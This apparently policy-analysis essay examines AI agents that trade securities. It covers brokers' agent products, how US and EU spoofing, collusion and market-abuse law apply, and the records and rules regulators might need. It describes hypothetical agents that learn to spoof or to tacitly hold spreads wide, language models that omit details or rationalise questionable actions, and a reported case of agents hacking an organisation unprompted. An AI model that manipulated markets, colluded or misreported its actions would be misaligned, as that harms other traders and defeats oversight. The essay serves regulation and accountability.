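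## Intent, identity and records when an agent places the order

Since 27 May 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent buy and sell shares for them. The customer opens a separate account, funds it, and connects an agent from another company. Robinhood sends a notification after each trade and provides a button that disconnects the agent (Robinhood, 2026). The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, which LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes as an open standard for linking AI agents to outside apps and services. According to K99.1FM's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began rolling out a similar product in March, and Coinbase and SoFi followed in June.

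Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, and the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. But if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. So Robinhood seems to keep some of the records an investigator would want, without promising to check them routinely. A customer contract can't release a broker from its duties under US securities law, but it is less clear how those duties apply to an agent the broker neither built nor chose.

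On 23 June, seven Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about trading by AI agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether using an outside agent changes a broker's obligations, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC requires safeguards such as order-size limits and transaction logs. They also asked whether similar agents could contribute to herding or manipulation. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply as of 13 August, though the SEC could have answered privately.

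Professional firms are more cautious. Business Quarter reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey published in October, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The summary also lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They may be right, but concern for their own jobs could bias their predictions.

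These answers don't rule out learning programs in narrower roles. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch market regulator AFM, reports that machine learning is already widespread in algorithmic trading. A firm could truthfully say that people decide what to trade while a learning program decides how to place the orders, and that program could learn to spoof.

### Three legal tests applied to two cases

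Suppose a firm rewards a learning agent only for profit. By trial and error, the agent learns the sequence from the first section, in which it posts a large buy order, sells at the higher price, and cancels the buy order. In a separate case, market makers A and B belong to different firms, and their agents have learned to keep the spread at four cents without exchanging messages.

To prove spoofing in US futures markets, authorities must show that a trader placed an order intending to cancel it before it traded. In the Coscia case, the programmer who wrote the trading software could describe what Coscia had asked for. Intent may be harder to prove when an AI agent was told only to make a profit, because US courts normally look for a company's intent in the people who act for it.

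The answer may therefore change from one day to the next. Suppose the agent starts spoofing on Monday, surveillance raises an alert on Wednesday, and on Thursday a manager reads the alert and leaves the agent running because it is making money. Before Thursday, it is hard to find anyone who intended the cancellations. After that, prosecutors could argue that the manager intended them. If the manager had ignored the alert without reading it, that would look more like recklessness, which is not enough for spoofing under the CFTC's 2013 guidance.

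Recklessness can be enough for liability under broader US rules against fraud and manipulation. Firms also have a duty to supervise their trading, which they can breach without intending to manipulate anything. The CFTC relied on that duty in its 2024 case against JPMorgan. The firm behind Monday's trades could therefore face a penalty even if nobody had committed spoofing.

The words "intent to cancel" also cause a problem. In one example by Cartea and colleagues, spoofing was profitable only when the market maker was better off if its large order traded. Even a person who used this method deliberately could truthfully deny intending to cancel, even though the order misled others.

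In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, if no person is behind a financial crime. He asks this after an attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation without human instruction.

**Agreement.** The main US law against collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one, which is why the phone calls mattered so much in the Nasdaq case. A and B have made no calls, and even if each firm notices the wide spread and separately decides to leave its agent running, the firms still have no agreement. Proof that a firm knew what its agent was doing would help prosecutors in the spoofing case but do little for them here.

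Investigators would need evidence of contact between the firms, perhaps through an intermediary. If both firms bought their agents from the same supplier with the understanding that the software would avoid undercutting, the contracts and sales emails might show an agreement that the trading data could not.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers conduct that secures an artificial price. The UK has kept a similar rule. A regulator bringing a civil case doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead, though criminal cases generally require intent.

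The spoofing agent's large buy order signals demand that isn't there, so it would probably break this rule on Monday. The rule is harder to apply to A and B, because anyone can trade at the prices they quote. A regulator could argue that a four-cent spread makes prices artificial, but it would first have to establish the competitive spread. European competition law is also hard to apply to them. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but allows firms to adapt independently to what their rivals do.

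| | Agent that learned to spoof | Two agents that learned to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Hard to prove until somebody at the firm knows | Doesn't apply, because the orders are genuine |
| US law against collusion | Doesn't apply to one firm acting alone | Probably no breach without an agreement |
| EU and UK market abuse rules | Probably a breach from the first misleading order | Uncertain, because the quotes are genuine |

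### Should effects be enough?

The best argument for an effects test is that an intent test can reward ignorance. Suppose two firms run the same spoofing agent. One inspects its agent's orders, discovers the pattern, and risks prosecution if it carries on. The other never looks, which gives it an advantage under an intent test. The duty to supervise reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the penalty for poor supervision may be much smaller than the penalty for manipulation.

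An effects test also suits how these agents learn. According to the AFM, a model doesn't assess whether an order is misleading but "merely learns that it works". The traders on the other side lose the same amount whether or not anybody planned to mislead them.

But honest orders can mislead people too. A pension fund might enter a buy order for 10,000 shares, then cancel it when bad news arrives. Anyone who raised a bid because of that order loses money, but the fund has done nothing wrong. The European rule allows for this because the fund really wanted the shares, so its signal was true. The trader's purpose is therefore still relevant, because an investigator has to ask what the order was for.

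An investigator may be able to find out by experiment why a learning agent placed an order. Suppose the firm has saved a copy of the agent, and the investigator shows it 1,000 order books while it holds shares to sell, then the same 1,000 while it holds none. If it posts the large buy order 900 times in the first test and ten times in the second, the order evidently helps it sell, since a genuine buyer would normally be keener to buy when it held nothing. Hendershott used similar reasoning about Avalon's holdings. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a result as proof of intent, but it would at least help show that the signal was false.

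An effects test is less attractive for tacit collusion. A's firm can see its own agent's orders but not why B's agent holds back, so it might be punished for an effect it could not detect. The remedy is also unclear. A regulator can order a firm to stop posting false orders, but ordering it to quote a narrower spread amounts to setting prices. If the regulator underestimates the risk of trading with better-informed traders, the firm may lose money or stop quoting.

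One compromise is to use effects to decide who must stop and repay the profit, and intent to decide who deserves punishment. But repayment alone would be a weak deterrent. The agent in the first section, which spoofs 200 times a day, earns $8,000 a day. If the regulator catches one day in 100 and takes back only that day's profit, the firm repays an average of $80 a day. A larger penalty would give the firm a reason to check its agent, but the agent would change only if the firm retrained it, altered its reward or restricted what it could do.

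### What the records would show

AFM concludes that firms remain fully accountable for their systems, however complex the technology. It wants firms to be able to show that safeguards still work after they deploy or retrain a model, because later training can weaken those safeguards. It says firms should at least document model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions.

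| Record | What an investigator could reconstruct | Example from the spoofing case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which program placed the order | Version 7 traded on Monday, so a test of version 9 would prove little |
| Retraining history | When the behaviour appeared and what the model had learned from | The spoofing began after the firm trained version 7 on its live trading results |
| Changes to the objective | What people rewarded or penalised | An employee had removed a penalty for cancelled orders the week before |
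| Interventions | What people noticed and did about it | The manager read the alert on Thursday and raised the agent's trading limit |

The last two records could restore some of the evidence of human intent that learning removes. With a learning agent, the nearest equivalent to Sarao's "cancel if close" request might be a change to the reward, which could be a single number in a settings file. Such a change could still be innocent, since a market maker might remove a cancellation penalty so that it can update quotes quickly.

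To study A and B, an investigator would need both firms' records. If the spread widened only after both agents had retrained while trading against each other, that would be consistent with learned coordination. The records would also show any update from a shared supplier, which would suggest herding instead.

These four records wouldn't be enough to rerun a particular decision. The investigator would also need the agent's inputs at that moment, including the order book, its holdings and any news, and any random numbers it used. An agent that learns after every trade has no fixed version, so the firm would have to save copies regularly. A one-gigabyte model saved at the end of each trading day takes up about 250 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Daily copies could still miss a change that appeared and disappeared within the day.

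Split ownership of the records may be a bigger obstacle than storing them. A Robinhood customer has the instructions, the broker has the orders, and the AI developer has the model. If the developer withdraws the version that the agent used, nobody else may be able to run it. Professional firms have a similar problem. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. AFM warns that a firm may be unable to reconstruct a trade if its suppliers don't provide logs and version control, and recommends that firms secure both by contract.

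A language model's explanation of a trade can't replace these records. AFM cites research in which language models under pressure left out relevant details or rationalised questionable actions. It advises against treating their output as evidence unless people have reviewed it and can trace it to the source data.

### Binding rules and proposals

The EU already has detailed rules for algorithmic trading, including RTS 6, which the AFM cites throughout its study. The AFM's own recommendations go further but are not binding.

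| | Already binding | Proposed or under discussion in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | EU exchanges must make members flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm | A named person or company behind every agent (AFM) |
| Records | EU firms must be able to reconstruct algorithmic trading decisions | The four records above as a minimum (AFM) |
| Testing | EU firms must test algorithms and make sure they don't behave in unintended ways | More attention to how models behave together (AFM) |
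| Halts | Exchanges pause trading after large price moves | A way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a crash (Breeden) |

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, also holds that regulated firms using AI remain fully responsible for meeting their obligations, according to AFM. ESMA set this out in a 2024 statement about services to retail investors, so it wasn't written with trading agents in mind.

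Breeden of the Bank of England said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. A rough calculation supports the second point. An agent that sends ten orders a second for six and a half hours sends 234,000 orders, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need 325 hours to approve them. Breeden's view is compatible with AFM's demand for continuing human oversight, because people can check a model's behaviour without approving each order. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed, but The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) points out that she proposed no specific ones.

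Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI strategies went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In November 2026 he added that agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, Jakubowski reports. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, but it considers their use in the most important financial functions still limited.

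US regulators have said less about trading agents in particular. In July, LexBlog described the SEC and the CFTC as actively building frameworks for governing AI, which are not yet rules. The SEC's 2026 agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping requirements, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. Such changes could affect how much evidence survives, but there is no sign yet that the SEC has agents in mind.

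AFM proposes that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. Investigators could then question the sponsor, but they might still not know which model was trading. If 5,000 customers used the same commercial model, their orders would look like 5,000 independent decisions when identified only by customer name. Labelling the model as well would reveal the common source and help investigators recognise herding.

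Labels depend on honest reporting, and a customer who copies an agent's suggestions by hand might not need one. Labels could also do harm if other traders could see them. Nasdaq dealers used odd eighths far more often on a system that hid their names. AFM warns that when a few firms dominate trading, they can more easily signal who they are and adapt to one another. Showing labels only to exchanges and regulators would be safer.

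To test an agent for learned manipulation before use, firms would need a simulated market, because a backtest would miss it. A pass would apply only to the version tested, so a firm that retrains its agent every night would also have to retest it every night. Testing for collusion is harder because collusion involves at least two agents. Twenty firms with one agent each would form 190 pairs, and no firm would willingly give its program to the other 19. An exchange or regulator could run the tests, but it would then hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

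Breeden also raised the possibility of including public policy goals in agents' objectives. Byrd's guided agents show why this is difficult. They scored well on his measure, but other traders still lost heavily to them.

US exchanges already halt share trading market-wide when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, whatever the cause. Pauses can work. In 2010, E-mini prices began to recover after a stop of only five seconds. But halts also prevent people from selling when they most need to, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them after they were triggered on two of the first four trading days.

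A switch that stopped only AI agents would let people keep trading, but it would depend on accurate labels. If agents were supplying most of the bids and offers, removing them could also make prices fall further. No such halt would affect A and B, because a market where two agents keep the spread at four cents looks calm.
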